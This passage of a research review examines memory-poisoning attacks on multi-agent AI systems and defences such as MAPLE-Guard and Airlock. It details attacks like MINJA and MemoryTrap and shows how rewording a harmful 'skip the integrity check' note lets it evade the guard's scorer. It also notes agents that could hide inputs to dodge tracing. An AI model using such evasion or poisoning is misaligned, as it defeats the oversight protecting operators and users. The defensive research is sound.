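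In tasks that used software tools, agents with only local memory completed 74.6% of the required steps. Full sharing raised this to 86.9%, but success on the isolation test fell from 97.1% to 72.4%. In coding tasks, full sharing raised the proportion of workflows finished from zero to 16%, but success on the isolation test fell from 89.4% to 71.9%.

The pattern did not hold in every case. Sharing lowered the proportion of completed coding steps from 77.1% to 61.7%, even though more whole workflows succeeded. In document searches, sharing raised isolation success from 60.9% to 80.6%. An agent with more context may sometimes be better at recognising that an item doesn't belong.

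The local-memory agents still received the results that their tasks required. After these handoffs, their success rate was 84.0% on tool tasks, compared with 86.7% under full sharing, and 89.5% on coding tasks, compared with 89.1%. Designers can therefore block general access to other agents' memories and keep the few exchanges that the work needs, although the gains in completed work show that the extra context was also useful.

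Too strict a design can stop an agent from completing most of its harmless tasks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports that in one comparison CaMeL, a defence that tightly constrains execution, blocked every attack but completed only 29.97% of harmless tasks. A less strict defence completed 59.85% but blocked fewer attacks. The paper's own system, which isolates parts of an agent's memory, best balanced blocking attacks with completing tasks. The system's developers ran this comparison, so an independent one would be more convincing.

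Agents with separate memories have less experience to learn from, but the measured loss is smaller than a simple count of sessions suggests. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that remembered only their own user's experience with agents that could also draw on other users' experience. On web tasks, sharing raised the rate of correct steps by 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points across four models. The test favoured sharing, because the agents' own histories contained nothing from the website they were using, and sharing helped most when relevant local experience was scarce.

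On a set of personal-assistant tasks, the model Qwen 3.6-27B did best when it had other users' experiences but not their preferences. It succeeded 26.93% of the time with local memory, 29.10% with others' experiences added, and 25.90% with both experiences and preferences added. Selective sharing also helped in *Learning to Share* (2026), where agents that worked in parallel with a selective shared memory were more accurate than agents without one and finished 8.4 minutes sooner on average.

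The evidence favours separate stores with narrow, deliberate exchanges over complete isolation. Supporters of separate stores can add that the drawback is mostly lost time, which an operator can recover, whereas an email or payment sent because of a bad lesson may be irreversible. Keeping a lesson private for a few weeks before sharing it also allows time for slow harm to appear while only one agent is affected.

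But once a lesson is a candidate for promotion to the whole fleet, isolation no longer protects the other agents from a fault that the reviewers miss. If the integrity-check note still looks like sensible advice after those weeks, how far it spreads depends entirely on how the reviewers check it.

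## The case for checking every entry to shared memory

Some researchers would keep shared memory for its benefits but check each entry at four points: when an agent writes it, when the system promotes it, when a search returns it and when another agent is about to use it. A review before promotion is only one chance to stop a bad lesson, and later checks can use evidence that wasn't available then. A lesson may look sensible when it is first reviewed, but within days several jobs that relied on it may have failed.

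### How a bad entry reaches another agent

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, treat the journey of a memory as a series of events,

$$e = (u, v, m, a, t)$$

in which item $m$ moves from source $u$ to destination $v$ through action $a$ in round $t$. The source and the destination can each be an agent or a store. The note about skipping integrity checks might travel like this:

1. **Write.** On Monday, agent A finishes a job after skipping the check and saves the note to its private store.
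2. **Promotion.** The job counts as a success, so the system copies the note to the shared store overnight.
3. **Retrieval.** On Friday, the check blocks one of agent B's jobs. B searches the shared store for help, and the note is a close match.
4. **Reuse.** The note enters B's prompt as past experience, and B skips the check.

Many defences for groups of agents inspect messages or map which agents talk to each other. Because A and B never exchange a message, these defences would find nothing on Friday to connect B's action with A. They could raise an alarm only if B's own behaviour looked wrong.

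Xiong and colleagues adapted six of these message-based defences to their own test system, in which attackers controlled three of eight agents. They counted a task as a success if at least about half of the other five agents gave a correct final answer. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, groups running the model gemma-4-31B succeeded on 24.1% of tasks with no defence, and none of the six defences raised that figure above 24.2%.

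The result was different for multiple-choice questions with another model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The measure there was retrieval damage, the share of the other agents' final outputs that failed after the agent had retrieved a poisoned entry. All six defences cut it from 51.4% to 11.0% or less. Watching messages can evidently limit the damage in some settings, even though failures can still spread through memory.

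### How serious the threat is

The best-known attack on agent memory is MINJA, which Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) described in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker is an ordinary user with no direct access to the memory store. Their questions lead the agent to save faulty records of its own reasoning. A record might link one patient's identifier to another patient's data. When someone later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the record as a worked example and may answer with the other patient's data.

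The researchers tested the attack on a shopping agent, a health-record agent and a question-answering agent, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries planted a malicious record, and 76.8% of later questions about the targeted subject produced the reasoning the attacker wanted. The second figure ranged from 57.0% to 98.9% across the test settings. All users shared one memory, which started either empty or with four harmless records, and other users' ordinary queries arrived between the attacker's.

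Because a clinic's memory would hold far more than four records, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a health-record agent with different starting conditions in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. The attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and an empty store. Success fell to 6.67% when the store began with six correct records, two of them about the targeted patient. The correct records matched later questions better and displaced the malicious ones from the search results. This protection weakened when the agent retrieved ten records per question instead of three, and attack success rose to 38%.

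This is a fair challenge to the headline figures, but it comes from one pair of patients. Sunil and colleagues also ranked records by how few character edits separated them from the question, which favours records that mention only the right patient. Dong and colleagues, who ranked records by similarity of meaning, saw a comparable decline in one health dataset, where attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100, but success stayed above 80% in a second health dataset and in the shopping test. Correct records also offer no protection on a subject the store has never covered. For example, the integrity-check note would compete with correct records only if agents had also saved the occasions when the check caught a bad file.

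Researchers have also compromised the memory of a commercial product, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In 2026, Cisco described a method it named MemoryTrap for planting content in the agent's memory. The content carried over into every project and session and survived reboots. The attack began with a routine developer workflow, according to *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article from the software-security foundation OWASP. Anthropic blocked the attack in version 2.1.50 by removing the capability from the system prompt, the standing instructions the agent receives.

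In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler of Cisco warns that one poisoned memory could pass between sessions, users and subagents. He recommends scanning memories whenever they move between agents, recording where they came from and what they were derived from, and quarantining corrupted ones quickly. Security researchers demonstrated such an attack, called MemoryTrap, which shows that it was possible but not that criminals had used it.

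The reported real-world use is commercial. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a user clicks the button, the instructions tell the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures count attempts, not memories that an assistant saved. The attempts also targeted individual users' personal assistants, so they are weak evidence of how often anyone attacks a store shared by many agents.

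### Why reading the text is not enough

The obvious check is to ask a model whether an entry looks malicious. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. With a general instruction to flag risky input, the model caught 123 of 135 attack queries in one health-record test, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. With an instruction written for this particular attack, it caught 131 of the 135, but it caught none of the 135 attack queries in the shopping test.

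Sunil and colleagues gave each candidate memory a trust score based on checks of the answer, the code and any suspicious phrases. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including the harmless ones. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of them poisoned, and gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0. A later filter on the same score could not have removed the poisoned entries without also removing the good ones.

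*Utility Under Attack* (2026) also reports that a defence applied when entries are written failed against a deliberately weak attack. These failures are the main argument for tracking an entry after it is stored and judging it by more than its wording.

### What MAPLE-Guard records and checks

MAPLE-Guard stores each memory's text with a record of the entry's scope (who may use it), its writer and source, the entries it derives from, and whether it is active or in quarantine. The record also includes a verification status, called taint, which marks content as unverified, external or known to be poisoned. Its values for utility $\rho$, trust $\tau$ and hazard $h$ change with experience. The agents' model receives the text and at most a few details of its origin.

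After each task, the guard updates every memory that an agent used. With $R = 1$ for success and $R = -1$ for failure, the new utility is

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = 0.8\rho_{\text{old}} + 0.2R$$

After each task, the trust and hazard scores change for every memory used, whether or not it affected the result. Success adds 0.03 to trust and subtracts 0.02 from hazard, while failure subtracts 0.05 from trust and adds 0.05 to hazard.

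To judge an entry, the guard computes eight signals between 0 and 1 and combines them with fixed weights:

$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{8} w_k r_k$$

The calculation uses phrase lists and arithmetic, without calling a language model. Its result feeds into the gates, which have different thresholds.

| Gate | Threshold for total risk | Other grounds for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Write | 0.50, if provenance risk is at least 0.45 or lineage risk at least 0.36 | Provenance risk of at least 0.45 combined with a claim of success or a tie to a set answer, each scoring at least 0.25; high hazard with low trust |
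| Promotion | 0.34 | The same combination; external or poisoned taint; hazard of at least 0.50; trust below 0.62; any such claim or tie in an unverified entry |
| Retrieval | 0.48 | Entry inactive or out of scope; high hazard with low trust; suspicious trigger phrases with limited trust |
| Reuse by another agent | None | Reader outside the entry's scope; entry inactive |

The write gate also rejects text that appears to contain passwords or keys. It admits some doubtful entries but attaches a warning and caps their trust at 0.25. Promotion has the lowest risk threshold, which makes sense because it can expose a private note to every agent. At retrieval, the guard ranks entries by relevance, utility and trust, and marks them down for risk, before it blocks any.

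### Scoring the integrity-check note

Suppose agent A writes: "Successful fix: skip the integrity check when it blocks a job." The note is private and unverified, and its source is a completed task. A has the default reputation of 0.5.

| Signal | What raises it | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Certain sources, unverified content, sharing with low trust | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.1296 |
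| Lineage | Records of handoffs, promotions or outside observations | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-claim | Words such as "verified" or "successful" | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.0448 |
| Instruction | Phrases that urge reuse or bypass a safeguard | 0.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer binding | Text that points to a multiple-choice letter | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Trigger | Cues typical of planted memories | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Cluster | Many retrieved entries that give the same letter | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
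| Agent distrust | A poor reputation of the agent that wrote the entry | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.0100 |

The note's provenance score is 0.54, with 0.30 for the source and 0.24 for unverified content. Its self-claim score is 0.32, with 0.14 for the word "successful" and 0.18 for making that claim in an unverified note. The total risk is only 0.184, far below 0.50, but the write gate still quarantines the note because these two scores together meet one of its other conditions.

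Deleting "Successful fix:" without changing the advice lowers the self-claim score to zero and total risk to 0.140, and the note enters A's private store. If the evaluator counts the finished job as a success, the starting values from the AppWorld tests would give the note a trust of 0.78 and a hazard of 0.05, which satisfy the promotion gate. One lineage mark for the promotion would raise the note's risk to about 0.18, still well under the retrieval threshold. The note can then reach the whole fleet, and every job that finishes using it will increase its trust.

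The guard caught the first version because it sounded confident. The dangerous advice itself added nothing to the score, because the list of suspicious phrases includes "skip verification" but not "skip the integrity check". Answer binding and clustering, which make up 16% of the total weight, look for multiple-choice letters, so they would be useless in a fleet that processes data files.

Several gates give less protection if they tend to miss the same bad entries. If three gates each missed 30% of bad entries independently, only 2.7% would get past all three. In the example, the write, promotion and retrieval gates use the same scorer, so they are likely to miss the same entries, and in the worst case the full 30% would get through.

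If a different evaluator marked A's task as a failure because the job had processed a corrupted file, the note would start with a trust of 0.42, and the promotion gate would block it.

### Four gates against one

Xiong and colleagues directly tested whether checks at several points work better than a filter at retrieval. They used a simplified form of AppWorld in which agents choose an action, with gemma-4-31B as the base model. Every version of the defense had the same risk scorer and the same information about each entry. They ran 200 tasks in each of four communication patterns, again with attackers controlling three of the eight agents, and averaged the results.

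| Version | Defence success | Retrieval damage |
|---|---|---|
| All four gates | 88.4% | 0.1% |
| Retrieval gate only | 65.0% | 21.6% |
| All four gates, utility not updated after tasks | 68.1% | 17.4% |
| All four gates, no feedback on correct answers | 67.7% | 16.3% |

The first two rows support checking every crossing. The full guard did better than the retrieval gate alone in all four communication patterns. Its advantage was largest when the agents communicated in a chain, where defence success was 82.5% with the full guard and 41.8% with the retrieval gate alone. In a tree, the gap was only 7.3 points. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each version had only one configured run per pattern.

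Promotion appears to be the most important crossing. In a separate test on LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about long chat histories, the team removed one gate at a time. Removing the promotion gate did the most harm, cutting defence success from 73.6% to 60.0% and raising retrieval damage from 0.9% to 14.5%.

The last row of the table shows a serious problem with using the guard outside a laboratory. After each task, an evaluator compared the agents' work with reference answers and gave the full version feedback on whether they had succeeded. Without that feedback, the four gates did only slightly better than the retrieval gate did with feedback. A company seldom has reference answers for its agents' daily work. It might use user complaints, later audits or automated tests instead, but these arrive late or miss errors.

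### Where the guard did badly

MAPLE-Guard's weakest result relative to another defence was on InjecAgent, a set of tests that hide harmful instructions in tool output. With gemma-4-31B as the agents' base model, its defence success was 33.3% and retrieval damage was 56.1%, compared with 14.8% and 84.4% without a defence. PIGuard, a trained detector that screens retrieved text for injected instructions, did better, with 60.5% and 32.3%. MAPLE-Guard reached 98.3% defence success on the same tests with the Qwen model, so its performance depends heavily on the base model.

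On LongMemEval with gemma-4-31B, MAPLE-Guard had less retrieval damage than PIGuard (0.7% against 4.1%) but a lower success rate (42.3% against 55.4%), so keeping poison out of the prompt doesn't guarantee that agents can still do their work. Together, the two defences reached 69.6% success with 1.7% damage, which suggests that a good text detector and checks on an entry's history catch different things. The researchers tested this combination in only two settings, neither of which was InjecAgent.

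The benefit also shrank in larger groups. The guard reduced retrieval damage from 26.5% to 23.2% with 30 agents in randomly connected networks, and from 24.3% to 21.8% with 50 agents. These tests also had more attackers, so group size may not be the cause, but they offer little assurance that the guard would help much in a fleet of 1,000.

The defence did little harm to performance in normal use. *Utility Under Attack* criticises most research on memory attacks for not measuring how a defence affects performance when nobody is attacking. Xiong and colleagues measured this in ten combinations of model and benchmark. Success fell by 1.4 or 1.5 points in three and rose in the other seven.

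### Attackers who know the rules

In the main tests, the attacker did not know about the guard. An attacker who did could study its phrase lists and thresholds, and the paper acknowledges that entries designed to stay below those thresholds may get through. Three of the published patterns for suspicious instructions can never match, because they look for capital letters in text the software has already converted to lower case.

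MAPLE-Guard also relies on the information about each entry being genuine. An attacker who could forge an entry's source or scope would undermine the signals that carry the most weight. In one of the five benchmarks, the test software set some of this information according to which agents were attackers, which gave MAPLE-Guard a clue that no real operator would have.

Judging entries one at a time can also miss harm that arises only when entries are combined. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack on self-evolving agents that uses individually harmless experiences in this way. A better phrase list would not solve that problem, because no single entry contains anything to find.

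Comparing entries with one another may help in some cases. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a system proposed by the security company Forcepoint that scores each memory. If a new memory contradicts an existing one, the system holds it until the user confirms it. This could stop the integrity-check note, however it is worded, if the store already contains the rule that the check is compulsory.

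### No silent widening of scope

Ding and colleagues include "scope non-expansion" among five rules that an agent's lasting memory should always obey, which means that a write to shared memory must never silently widen an entry's scope. The scope is the set of users, tasks, tools, times or groups the entry may be used for. Checking this requires no judgement about whether the entry is true.

Suppose the integrity-check note comes from a project that processes disposable test files, where skipping the check may be sensible. If an agent summarises the project's lessons for the whole fleet without mentioning that the files were disposable, other agents will skip the check on customers' files.

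For an entry $m'$ that an agent derives from earlier entries $m_1, \dots, m_n$, the rule can take this form:

$$\sigma(m') \subseteq \sigma(m_1) \cap \dots \cap \sigma(m_n)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the set of permitted uses. If one source is open to a team of 50 agents and another to a group of 200, and only 20 agents belong to both, a summary of the two sources is open to those 20 at most. Anyone who wants to share it more widely has to request a promotion, which a reviewer can refuse or an explicit rule can block.

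MAPLE-Guard follows part of this principle. Its write gate leaves an entry's requested scope unchanged, its promotion gate checks requests to share the entry with a team, and its reuse gate blocks readers outside the scope. But the reuse gate does not restrict agents that read the shared store directly.

A scope rule cannot stop a promotion that a reviewer approves by mistake. But if the system also logs each retrieval, the operator can find out which agents received the bad entry.

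## The case for tracing and cutting off a fault after it has spread

A log of retrievals can limit damage that no earlier check prevented. Suppose the integrity-check note passed every gate and a customer has now reported a corrupted file. Deleting the note would keep new agents from reading it but would not stop the 300 that already have. Shutting down the whole fleet would stop them, but also 700 agents that never read the note. With the log, an operator can identify the agents that read the note and those that later used their work, and stop only those.

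An agent that reviews another's actions may read the same bad record, so review is not a reliable substitute for tracing the fault and cutting it off. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) describes a test in which three agents shared a store that still returned a policy after it was revoked. In one version, the acting agent made an unsafe decision in 360 of 810 runs. The reviewing agent agreed in 294 of those 360, even though the acting agent had written nothing to the store.

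Zhan and colleagues built *Airlock*, a system that traces a fault through the agents that used it and blocks the harmful actions that could follow. It runs on EdgeCitadel, software that runs agents on several machines and carries everything they send one another.

### A tree for permissions and a graph for data

EdgeCitadel arranges tasks in a tree. When a parent task $p$ hands work to a child task $c$, the child's permissions can only narrow:

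$$\text{Scope}(c) \subseteq \text{Grant}(\text{agent}(c)) \cap \text{Scope}(p)$$

$\text{Grant}$ is what the administrator allows the child's agent to do. If the parent may read files and switch lamps, and the child's agent may read files and send email, the child may at most read files. A privileged program on each machine, the site daemon, enforces this rule along with time limits and quotas. Agents never hold device passwords, so they must send each command through the daemon.

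The tree does nothing about bad data, since an agent can act on a wrong schedule without exceeding its permissions. Airlock therefore keeps a graph of which outputs each task read. Its arrows run from a piece of work to whatever used it, and between successive turns of a conversation that draw on the same memory. Each daemon writes these events to a journal, and a central coordinator combines the journals.

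A task is tainted if the fault began there, or if it used something from a tainted source after that source became tainted:

$$\text{taint}(v) \iff v \in X_0 \;\lor\; \exists (u \to v): \text{taint}(u) \land t_{\text{taint}}(u) \leq t_{\text{use}}(u \to v)$$

$X_0$ is the set of places where the fault began, and $u \to v$ means that $v$ used $u$. Suppose agent B reads the integrity-check note at 10:05. Agent C is still clean if it used B's work at 10:00, but it becomes tainted too if it uses that work again at 10:10.

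The rule marks everything exposed to the bad data as tainted, whether or not the data influenced it. In the fleet of 1,000, it would taint all 300 agents that read the note, including the 150 that ignored it. Unless a task declares which inputs it used, the daemon counts every input the task received as used. When Zhan and colleagues tried Airlock on three coding assistants revising a document, three writes based on out-of-date text tainted 11 of the 22 entries on the assistants' message board.

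*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) proposes a finer rule in a system called NeuroTaint. The system passes taint from old content to new only where the old content helped cause the new, and it gives each mark a confidence score between 0 and 1. That could spare many of the 150 agents that ignored the note, but a wrong estimate would leave an affected agent running.

### Full quarantine and the minimum cut

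Airlock responds with full quarantine by default. When an alert identifies a faulty output, the controller follows the graph forward and pauses every tainted task that is still active. It also removes those tasks' ability to act and holds all outputs and pending actions the fault has reached.

This can stop a lot of harmless work, so Airlock has a second mode, the optimised cut. The operator first marks some actions as protected, such as commands to devices. Tainted work may continue as long as it has no route to a protected action.

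To find the routes, the controller draws a second graph, $G_C$, of the work now in progress and what each task could do next. It then considers the available switches, which include pausing a task, holding a message and withdrawing one permission. Each switch $a$ has a cost $c(a)$, an estimate of the healthy work it would interrupt. The controller chooses the cheapest set $C$ that separates the tainted work $s$ from the protected actions $t$:

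$$\min_{C \subseteq \mathcal{A}} \sum_{a \in C} c(a) \quad \text{such that no path } s \to t \text{ remains in } G_C \setminus \bigcup_{a \in C} \hat{R}(a)$$

A switch counts only if it can act before the harm occurs. $R(a)$ is the set of links that switch $a$ removes, and $\hat{R}(a)$ is the part of that set for which the controller gives the switch credit. A link $e$ belongs to $\hat{R}(a)$ only if the time left is longer than the time the switch needs:

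$$d(e) - t_{\text{now}} > L_a + \beta$$

Here $d(e)$ is the earliest time an action on link $e$ could take effect, $L_a$ is the expected delay in reaching the machine that holds the switch, and $\beta$ is an allowance for planning. With the default values of 400 milliseconds for $L_a$ and 50 milliseconds for $\beta$, a switch gets credit for blocking a command due in one second but not one due in 0.3 seconds.

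Finding the least disruptive set of switches is computationally hard in general, but it is easy when the switches on a task are nested, meaning that pausing the task blocks everything that withdrawing one of its permissions would block. A standard maximum-flow calculation then gives the exact answer, and took about 0.03 milliseconds in the tests.

Agents keep working while the commands travel, and the delay estimates can be wrong. The controller therefore adds wider temporary holds when time is short or its checks fail. It releases them only after every affected machine has confirmed its orders and the coordinator has read each journal up to that confirmation. Zhan and colleagues call this moment $\tau_1$ and prove that, under several assumptions, no tainted task can carry out a protected action from then on.

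### A bad schedule in a smart home

The main worked example is a smart-home service with three agents. A planner writes a schedule for the devices once, at the start. An assistant then receives a request every two seconds on average, and 30% of these involve switching a desk lamp. The assistant keeps earlier turns in memory, so one bad entry in the schedule can affect everything it does afterwards. The third agent operates two other devices and never reads the schedule.

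The researchers corrupted the schedule and raised the alert either before the assistant read the schedule or 15 seconds after it started work. By the late alert, 15 of the 81 tasks were tainted and seven bad lamp commands had already run. Another 13 bad commands could still be prevented, and the first was due 7.6 seconds later. The table shows what happened after the late alert, averaged over five runs.

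| Response | Bad lamp commands | Tainted answers | Correct answers | Commands from the healthy agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Reject the source | 13 | 33 | 0 | 10 |
| Stop the team | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimised cut | 0 | 32.6 | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the planner's output did not help because the assistant had already taken it in. Blocking all devices protected the lamp but also stopped the healthy agent. Full quarantine did no better here than stopping the team, since both silenced the assistant and did not affect the healthy agent.

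The optimised cut withdrew only the assistant's permission to command devices. The assistant could therefore keep answering users, but none of its answers counted as correct. Zhan and colleagues had classed answers to users as unprotected. If users act on those answers, it may be better to stop the assistant from answering, and to do that the operator would have to mark the answers as protected too.

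With the early alert, the simplest response, rejecting the source, worked best. It prevented every bad command and kept all 45 answers correct in all five runs. Each of Airlock's modes blocked the assistant's first read in only one run of five, so each averaged nine correct answers. If an operator counts wrong answers as useful work, the optimised cut will preserve them. In simulation, it blocked the first read in all 120 runs once the researchers gave tainted answers no value.

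A second smart-home test used real lamps and language models in 161 runs across six set-ups. The agents prepared three meeting rooms and a lobby from a shared calendar in which the researchers had corrupted one booking. The model that read the booking accepted it in every faulty run. Without containment, the runs on one local model, Qwen 3.8 27B, produced 60 wrong actions after the alert, and 20 runs on other models produced 75. Runs with either of Airlock's modes produced none. The lamps' history confirmed that none of the 704 commands Airlock held reached a lamp.

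The optimised cut was more useful in the meeting-room case. When the bad booking entered through the planner, full quarantine left all six of the users' questions unanswered. Under the cut, the assistant answered five correctly and got only the question about the affected room wrong. The bad booking had reached the assistant but left most of its information correct, which a rule based on exposure cannot detect.

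### Healthy work kept

Most of the evidence comes from 1,832 runs on a test system with three sites on two computers. In the controlled comparisons, the agents followed fixed plans, so the researchers could put the same fault into the same work and vary only the response to it. They compared Airlock with the controls in A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, and in LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. A run passed if no tainted protected action took place after the alert.

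| Control | Runs that passed | Healthy work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel all agents | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| A2A, block the faulty output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| LangGraph, cancel the run | 18 of 18 | 0% |
| LangGraph, return to a checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

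Returning to a checkpoint eventually finished the healthy work, but it reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. If those actions were payments, customers would pay twice. LangGraph can also block a step and then resume, but only 6 of 18 runs with that control passed. The paper's headline range comes from matched runs, in which the optimised cut kept 68 to 96 percentage points more work than LangGraph's three controls.

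These results are good evidence for tracing, but weaker evidence for the minimum cut. In a separate comparison of 54 runs, a simple version of Airlock held tainted outputs and actions without pausing any agent or calculating a cut. It passed every run and kept 94% of the healthy work. Zhan and colleagues had predicted that the minimum cut would contain the fault in more runs than this simple version when tainted agents took undeclared actions and started new tasks, but both passed all 12 such runs.

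The cut had its clearest advantage over full quarantine when the fault spread as fast as the test allowed. It kept all the healthy work, while quarantine kept 54%, but this result comes from just ten runs of one workflow. In 1,860 simulated pairs with spreading faults, the pass rate was 0.91 percentage points higher with the cut than with quarantine, but the cut kept 0.76 points less work. Full quarantine also needed fewer than half as many control messages, so it looks like the sensible default until an operator can show that it stops too much work.

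Deadlines mattered only when commands travelled slowly. With four seconds of added delay, a version of the cut that ignored deadlines failed one run in 12, while the normal version passed every run.

Recording every exchange also takes time. A handoff between agents took up to 836 milliseconds, compared with at most 50 in A2A. The difference mostly disappeared in full workflows, where total running time stayed within 8.5% of A2A's in either direction.

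### What the guarantee depends on

Tracing and cutting off a fault begins only after an alert. In most of these tests, the researchers raised the alert themselves and named the true source of the fault. In another test, EdgeCitadel's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults, but those agents had exceeded their permissions or time limits. An agent that makes a wrong calendar booking exceeds neither, and the same is true of one that skips an integrity check, unless someone has written a rule against it.

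An alert may also identify only a symptom, such as the customer's corrupted file, so the controller has to work backwards through the graph. In 36 runs with a single such alert, it ranked the symptom first and the true source second every time. Because it cut off only what the symptom had reached, it missed other branches that the source had fed. All nine runs of the workflow with such branches failed, while the other 27 passed. In the fleet, the controller would stop the job that produced the corrupted file but leave the other readers of the note running. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) addresses this problem with AgentLocate, a method for finding the responsible agent and the earliest step that made the failure inevitable.

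Airlock can trace and block only what passes through its own software. Its graph would not include a channel like the shared package repository in the July 2026 OpenAI incident, which motivates the paper, unless the operator had registered that channel.

Even ordinary controls for stopping an agent can fail. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested these controls in six widely used agent frameworks. Five of them can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, a second action in the same step could go ahead during the pause, so a refusal came too late to prevent it. Actions also took effect after the framework had reported that the run was cancelled or out of time. When live models ran on unmodified frameworks, the flaw appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs. More natural customer-service tasks did not trigger it, because the models made their changes one at a time.

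Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that must approve each action before it happens. The gate blocked every failure in the study, provided no action can bypass it. Airlock rechecks permissions at the moment an action takes effect, which should likewise stop late actions, provided none can bypass the check.

The proof also assumes that faulty agents don't try to evade the system. Airlock covers an agent that obeys an instruction hidden in a web page, but not one that attacks the controls, for example by leaving the bad note off its list of declared inputs.

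The most immediate practical limit is the number of agents. When Zhan and colleagues ran 63 agents, the journals reached the coordinator tens of seconds late, with a median delay of 90.8 seconds in the worst run. None of the 22 runs reached $\tau_1$, and only one avoided a harmful action after the alert. The coordinator detected that it lacked information, so it never declared a fault contained and released no holds early.

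The same test casts doubt on the simulations. The paper reports 24,266 simulation records, with no harmful action after confirmed containment. But the simulator treated each journal entry as immediately visible. It predicted that every run with 32 sites would pass, but all ten runs in the test failed. The paper says the present design is limited to roughly ten agents on three machines, so a fleet of 1,000 would have to divide its records among many coordinators. Nobody has yet shown that the guarantee would still hold with that change.

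### What stays in memory

Airlock blocks actions but leaves the agent's memory unchanged, so the smart-home assistant never recovered after the late alert. Marking items as tainted can also hinder repair. In the document test, agents had to read the out-of-date text to correct it, and the open incidents caused the controller to recalculate its cuts 23 times. Zhan and colleagues suggest letting someone explicitly clear an item after it is repaired.

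Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, use a similar graph to repair the memory itself. Their method takes a memory that someone has already identified as faulty and proceeds as follows:

1. It follows the recorded links to every claim, plan, action and later memory that depended on the fault.
2. It keeps anything that also has support from an unaffected source.
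3. It deletes the faulty memory and marks the unsupported steps as invalid.
4. It reruns only the invalid steps that the final answer needs.

On 150 constructed cases in shopping, travel and customer support, this method produced a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair and 34.0% when the system only deleted the memories the agent had retrieved.

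The repairs did not always last. When Wang and colleagues asked the final question again, 26.6% of the repaired cases failed, compared with 12.1% for the repairs chosen by a model. The failure rate was highest for out-of-date memories, at 78.1%. Rerunning most of the steps cut the overall rate to 7.1% but required 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7. These figures come from single runs.

The test for independent support is also lenient. If a plan sets both a destination and a budget, one sound source for the destination is enough to keep the whole plan. Repairing one agent's memory also cannot remove copies of a bad skill from other libraries.

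### Agents run by different organisations

Airlock's coordinator reads every machine's journal and can pause any agent. A company can set this up for its own fleet, but a supplier seems unlikely to give a customer the same power over its agents. If the customer's integrity-check note reaches the supplier, the trace will probably stop at the boundary between the two companies.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), recommends that organisations build tracing into the infrastructure they share. Each piece of data would carry a tag that shows its origin and stays with it through every handoff. To reconstruct an incident, the organisations would also need a common way to identify agents and a log that reveals tampering. Each organisation would sign the record of its own agents' actions. Reid and colleagues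 point out that a signature shows that an organisation stands by its record, but does not prove that the action took place.

Much of this infrastructure is still missing. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agent systems record their work, found no benchmark that tests the whole chain of evidence. The descriptions it reviewed also did not establish that the records were protected from tampering. On the open internet, where agents interact with parties they don't know, there is no central body to run such a log.

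Withdrawing permission across organisations is easier to define than tracing data. Suppose agent A authorises C, which belongs to the same company, and C authorises D at another company. If A withdraws C's authority and the first company can update only its own agents, C stops but D carries on. If agent B has also authorised C, an order to stop every agent authorised through A would stop C and D, although both still have valid authority through B.

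Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, avoid both errors by comparing the agents that have authority before and after the withdrawal. If $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents that some chain of authority reaches in graph $G$, withdrawing link $e$ should stop

$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

Liu and colleagues replayed 500 recorded workflow runs, and the rule preserved all 320 cases in which a shared agent still had another source of authority. Organisations can check the result from signed records without asking a central service. However, Liu and colleagues leave open how to handle late updates and dishonest organisations that sign conflicting records.

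This rule also differs from taint tracing, which marks an agent as tainted after one bad input. The rule lets an agent keep running as long as it has one valid source of authority, so if C has read the integrity-check note, C can go on skipping checks under B's authority.

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) observes that each organisation can still contain a fault in its own systems using its own logs. But when two organisations' logs conflict, neither set is authoritative, and a compromised system may falsely report that it has contained the problem. The paper describes an agreement, made before any incident, that names a coordinator, someone to oversee recovery and someone to settle disputes.

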